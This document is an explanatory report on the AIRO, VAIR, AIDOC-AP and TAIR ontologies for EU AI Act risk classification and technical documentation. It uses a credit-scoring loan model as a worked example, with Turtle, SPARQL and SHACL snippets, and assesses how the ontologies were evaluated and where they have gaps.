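Golpayegani and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin built two linked resources to deal with these problems. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 classes and 61 relations between them, and supplies general concepts such as "purpose", "provider" and "risk". The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific classes, including 118 purposes, 32 capabilities and 44 sources of risk. The two began as one ontology, which the researchers split because the general concepts hardly changed while the lists of examples kept growing.

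They used the Act's definition of a concept where there was one. Five definitions came from Article 3, including those of provider and deployer, and another thirteen came from ISO standards.

To decide what the ontologies had to contain, the researchers wrote four sets of competency questions, which cover whether a system is high-risk, its intended purpose, its documentation, and its entry in the EU database. The doctoral thesis *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation* (Golpayegani, 2025) lists the documentation questions, including who the provider is, what data the system processes, whom each risk affects, and how much risk remains after the provider's measures against it. Another question is how much control people have over the output. Of the six possible answers, "can challenge the output" fits the refused applicant best.

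No question covers the system's general logic or main design choices, which Annex IV requires, or how a deployer should interpret a score. Golpayegani acknowledges that AIRO and VAIR are not enough for the technical file, notably because they can't describe processes such as testing. The thesis analyses the 2021 proposal's version of Annex IV, but Golpayegani checked the adopted text and found few relevant changes.

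VAIR covers harm in little detail, with only four consequences and five impacts. The thesis attributes this to a lack of information in its sources and to the way risks depend on context. A provider will often have to add consequences and impacts of its own.

### A third definition of risk

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. The ISO vocabulary for risk management defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and that effect can be good or bad. Golpayegani and colleagues wrote their own definition for AIRO, in which risk is a "state of uncertainty associated with an AI system" that could cause harm and is described by its sources, consequences, impacts, likelihood and severity.

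AIRO differs from the ISO definition by leaving out good effects. It also separates a consequence, which is the direct result for someone's objectives, from an impact, which is the effect on people, society or the environment. The researchers made this distinction because scientists at the Joint Research Centre had criticised ISO standards for looking at risk from the organisation's side. The error for young borrowers in the loan example shows how the concepts fit together:

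| AIRO concept | Entry for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Risk source | The model ignores age, although borrowers under 25 with a score of 60 default less often than older ones |
| Risk | The score overstates the risk for applicants under 25 |
| Consequence | The bank loses business from young people who would have repaid |
| Impact | Those young people do not get a loan |
| Risk control | The instructions for use warn loan officers about the error |

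AIRO also defines risk differently from the Act. The Act treats risk as a magnitude that depends on likelihood and severity, whereas AIRO treats it as the situation itself, to which the firm attaches likelihood and severity as details. This is practical for recordkeeping because the firm can enter a risk before anyone has measured it. But if the firm never adds those details, the entry is still valid in AIRO even though it doesn't show an authority how large the risk is in the Act's sense.

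### The Data Privacy Vocabulary

The larger Data Privacy Vocabulary also includes concepts from AIRO and VAIR. A community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets technical standards for the web, maintains the vocabulary and first built it mainly around the GDPR. After discussing whether AI was within its scope, the group created extensions for AI and for the AI Act, and expanded its existing ones for technology and risk.

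The bank could therefore describe its data, the purpose of the processing and its legal basis once, then use that description under both laws and in its fundamental rights impact assessment. The group's review was a useful outside check, but the members judged whether the concepts belonged in a shared vocabulary, not whether a file written with them would comply with the Act.

### The loan model in eight statements

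Turtle is a text format for statements of this kind. A short description of the loan model could look like this, leaving out the lines that give the web addresses of the vocabularies:

```
ex:loanModel a airo:AISystem ;
    airo:hasVersion ex:version_1_3 ;
    airo:isProvidedBy ex:softwareFirm ;
    airo:isDeployedBy ex:bank ;
    airo:isAppliedWithinDomain vair:PrivateService ;
    airo:hasPurpose vair:AssessingCreditworthiness ;
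    airo:hasAISubject vair:NaturalPerson ;
    airo:hasRisk ex:errorForUnder25s .
```

The prefix before each name shows where the name comes from, and "ex" marks names that the firm chose itself. The first line identifies the loan model as an AI system. The other lines give its version, provider, deployer, field of use, purpose, the kind of person it assesses, and one known risk.

A program can use these statements to test whether Annex III covers the model. Golpayegani analysed the 25 uses in the annex and found that five facts are enough to tell them apart: the domain, the purpose, the system's capability, the deployer and the person affected. For credit scoring, only three of them matter. This query, in the language SPARQL, checks all three:

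```
ASK {
  VALUES ?domain  { vair:PublicService vair:PrivateService }
  VALUES ?purpose { vair:AssessingCreditworthiness
                    vair:DeterminingCreditScore }
  ?system a airo:AISystem ;
      airo:isAppliedWithinDomain ?domain ;
      airo:hasPurpose ?purpose ;
      airo:hasAISubject vair:NaturalPerson .
}
```

The answer is "true", so the model is probably high-risk. The thesis implements its rules in SHACL, a language for checking data against conditions. SHACL produces a detailed report only when data fail a check, so Golpayegani wrote the rules to make high-risk systems fail. The report then names the point of Annex III that makes the system high-risk. Golpayegani tested each rule on one invented case that met the condition and one that did not, and built a free web tool that applies the rules to five answers from the user.

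The rules leave out the Article 6 exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, but credit scoring can't use that exception anyway. A bigger weakness, acknowledged in the thesis, is that the result depends on a correct description of the system. If the firm entered "cash-flow planning" as the purpose and still sold the model to lenders, the query would return "false".

### Finding a missing item

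Annex IV requires the firm to document how it measured the model's accuracy. The next query lists every system whose description contains no measurement of quality:

```
SELECT ?system WHERE {
  ?system a airo:AISystem .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?system dqv:hasQualityMeasurement ?result }
}
```

The query returns the loan model because none of the eight statements mentions a test result. A reasoner would not have reported this gap, since OWL treats missing information as unknown. The query counts anything not stated as missing, which is what someone checking a file needs.

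Once the firm adds a line that links the model to a test result, the model disappears from the list, even if the result is wrong or covers only borrowers over 25. The firm could write a stricter query that looks for separate results by age group, but someone would first have to realize that those results are needed.

Queries can also follow a chain of facts. One query in the thesis traces a system's risks to their impact on the right to non-discrimination and checks whether the provider has recorded any logging measure against them. An equality body could use a similar query to find every credit-scoring system with a recorded risk for young applicants and no measure against it. If the documentation consisted of text documents, someone would have to read each document to find these systems.

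Golpayegani also wrote a short program that collects licence information from model documentation on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A provider that builds on another company's model could gather the supplier's information in the same way, if the supplier publishes it in a compatible format.

### AIDOC-AP: modelling Annex IV with a language model

Neumaier and colleagues designed AIDOC-AP specifically for the technical file. It is an application profile, which selects terms from existing vocabularies, including AIRO and VAIR, and adds new ones where those vocabularies have gaps. The researchers divided Annex IV into 22 requirements and attached more than 50 competency questions to them, such as "Are test logs and reports available?" A language model proposed terms, definitions and axioms, which the researchers reviewed and then checked for contradictions with a reasoner.

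The profile includes a class for transparency measures, where the firm could record the screen that recalculates an applicant's score. An authority could then learn that the screen exists, but not whether loan officers understand it. The profile leaves out the activities of monitoring a system after sale, although Annex IV requires the documentation to include the monitoring plan.

A language model also proposed links between AIDOC-AP and six other ontologies, such as a statement that two classes mean the same thing. The researchers judged all the links to five of these ontologies correct, but only about two-thirds of the six links to RAINS, an ontology for AI accountability. The model had given every link a confidence of at least 0.85, so its confidence scores could not replace the researchers' review.

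To measure progress, three language models estimated how well each version of the profile covered each requirement, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (excellently). The second version added terms for software architecture, and the third added terms for data:

| Average estimate | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requirements | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Five most improved requirements | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
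| Data governance | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Declaration of conformity | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The overall rise is plausible because it appeared with all three models. The individual scores are harder to trust. For example, the estimate for data governance jumped when the researchers added terms for software architecture, then fell slightly when they added the terms for data. Some of this may be chance, because the researchers ran the models at a setting that lets their answers vary. Neumaier and colleagues stress that nobody has compared the scores with expert judgments and that the scores don't guarantee compliance.

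The researchers also applied the profile to a working system that forecasts energy demand. An ontology engineer spent about ten hours turning the developers' existing documents into 364 statements about 85 items, including 14 software components and 5 data sets. That is a short time, but it doesn't include writing the original documents. The researchers don't report how many of the competency questions the result could answer, and they leave that test to future work. It is the most important missing test, because it would replace a language model's estimate with a count. The researchers also plan to write SHACL rules that automatically check a file against Annex IV.

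### TAIR: linking legal duties to standards

A provider that relies on a harmonised standard needs to know which of the Act's requirements the standard covers. In *Ontology-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements from Regulations and Standards*, Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024) present the Trustworthy AI Requirements ontology (TAIR) as a way to find out. They look for clauses in a law or standard that contain "shall" or "shall not", split them into single duties, and link each duty to the defined terms it mentions.

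They extracted 118 requirements for providers, 46 defined concepts and 23 other terms from the Act. The adopted Article 3 has 68 definitions, so some definitions are missing. The requirements also don't include the bank's duty to explain its decision under Article 86, because that duty falls on deployers.

When the transparency standard appears, someone could link each of its clauses to the duties in Article 13. A query would then list the duties without a matching clause, and the software firm would know which ones it had to show it met without relying on the standard. But each link would record only an editor's opinion that the clause and the duty correspond.

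Hernandez and colleagues checked TAIR with OOPS!, a program that looks for 32 common design faults, and found only minor ones. Their two online demonstrations cover only the Act, and the paper reports no results for any standard. TAIR may well help people organise a comparison, but this evidence doesn't show that it can identify which standards meet the Act's requirements.

### Exam proctoring, Uber and VioGén

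AIRO and VAIR passed more tests. They contain the concepts needed to answer their competency questions, the reasoners found them consistent, and an automated check gave them full marks for how easily others can find and reuse them. Golpayegani and colleagues also used them to describe three systems:

- Proctify, an invented program that watches students' faces during online exams and alerts an instructor to suspicious behaviour. Its recorded risks include lower accuracy for students with darker skin.
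- Uber's identity check, which compared drivers' faces with their registered accounts. Drivers could lose their contracts after two failed checks, and the system reportedly failed more often for members of ethnic minorities.
- VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate the risk that a victim of gender violence will be attacked again.

The cases come from education, employment and policing, which is good evidence that the concepts apply to more than one field. But the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves and chose real systems that had detailed public documentation. They don't report whether a second person would have described the same system the same way. If two providers used different classes for the same fact, a query could find one file and miss the other.

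VioGén also shows how a true record can mislead. Police officers could raise the risk score if they thought it was too low. A file could correctly list this option as a risk control, and a query for human oversight measures would find it. But according to an external audit cited by Golpayegani and colleagues, officers trusted the score in most cases despite warning signs. An authority would have to study what the officers did to learn that.

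For the loan model, too, an authority can confirm the firm's test results only by repeating the tests or examining the data. Whether the model is "sufficiently transparent" for the bank remains a legal judgment. A structured file would still save the authority time, because software could check for missing items while people concentrated on these harder questions.

The only user study was of AI Cards, one-page summaries of a system and its risks that software can generate from AIRO statements. Golpayegani surveyed 23 students, 18 academics, and 9 people from industry, policy and standards bodies. Of these 50 people, 86% considered the visual version useful. The mean usability score was 63 out of 100, slightly below the 68 that usability researchers usually treat as average. Respondents gave their opinions of an example card, but they didn't have to use a card to find an error or fill one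 in for a real system.

### Who uses these ontologies?

In July 2026, Golpayegani and colleagues reviewed 111 different works that cited AIRO or VAIR. Ten of them appear in both lists of citing works, so the lists have 121 entries in total.

| | AIRO | VAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Citing works reviewed | 63 | 58 |
| Reused the ontology itself | 22 | 8 |
| Reused the legal analysis | 3 | 14 |
| Evaluated the work | 0 | 2 |

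Most of the others mention the ontologies only as background or related research. But companies as well as universities have reused this work. IBM Research used AIRO in a system for managing AI risks, and Nokia Bell Labs adopted the five facts for identifying Annex III uses. In one Nokia project, AI practitioners and compliance experts helped validate those facts as part of a template for impact assessments. This validation is stronger evidence than a citation, but it covers how to describe a system's use, not the whole technical file.

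Integrating AIRO into the Data Privacy Vocabulary has had little effect so far, since the review found only two studies that used AIRO through it. The review also reports no case of an authority assessing a file built with these ontologies, which is unsurprising because the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

### Keeping up with the law

EU institutions published seven versions of the Act between April 2021 and July 2024, and the researchers revised their ontologies as the text changed. AIRO needed few changes, mostly to definitions, while VAIR and the rules for Annex III needed many more. This difference supports the decision to separate general concepts from lists of examples. The researchers deliberately kept some purposes that lawmakers had dropped from Annex III, so a purpose can appear in VAIR without being high-risk.

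The ontology's public code history records every change, but no separate intermediate versions were released. A provider that has to keep its file for ten years would therefore need to save a copy of the ontology with it, because the definitions that the file refers to could later change.

More revisions are likely. The seven versions end before the Omnibus, which Golpayegani and colleagues mention but don't analyse. For example, the thesis's catalogue format for the EU database follows Annex VIII as it stood before the Omnibus shortened one of the entries. The researchers also relied on ISO standards because no harmonised standard existed, and those now being written may define terms differently again.

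### Fixing one reading of the law in code

Turning a legal text into rules means choosing an interpretation of it. For example, lawyers disagree about whether Article 13 can require a system to have an explanation feature or only requires the instructions to describe one that exists. A SHACL rule reflects the stricter reading if it makes such a description mandatory in every file, and the looser one if it leaves the description optional. Either way, the firm sees only whether its file passed, and may never learn that lawyers disagree.

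Golpayegani replies that the thesis offers a conceptual model of the text, not a legal interpretation. This reply is incomplete, because the web tool reports whether a system is high-risk, and a company could act on the result. Golpayegani is more careful about the database format and doesn't specify which items are mandatory, arguing that this requires official guidelines.

The thesis contains better replies. Golpayegani discussed the analysis with legal and technical researchers, including some at the Joint Research Centre, who gave their personal views. The rules are also public, so anyone can inspect and change them, whereas the same assumptions may go unnoticed in a consultant's private checklist. Publishing the rules mainly helps people who can read SHACL, and a bank's lawyer would need a plain-language version of each rule beside the code.

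Rules written in code can also encode more than one reading of the Act. Annex III lists certain lie detectors, and a developer could record lie detection as either the purpose or the capability of such a system. Golpayegani's rules accept both. Golpayegani also wrote separate sets of rules for the Council's 2022 draft and the final Act, so a user can check one system against each. A developer could likewise write separate rules for each reading of a disputed provision. If a firm's file passed on one reading of Article 13 and failed on another, the software could report both results, and the firm would know to consult a lawyer before selling its model.
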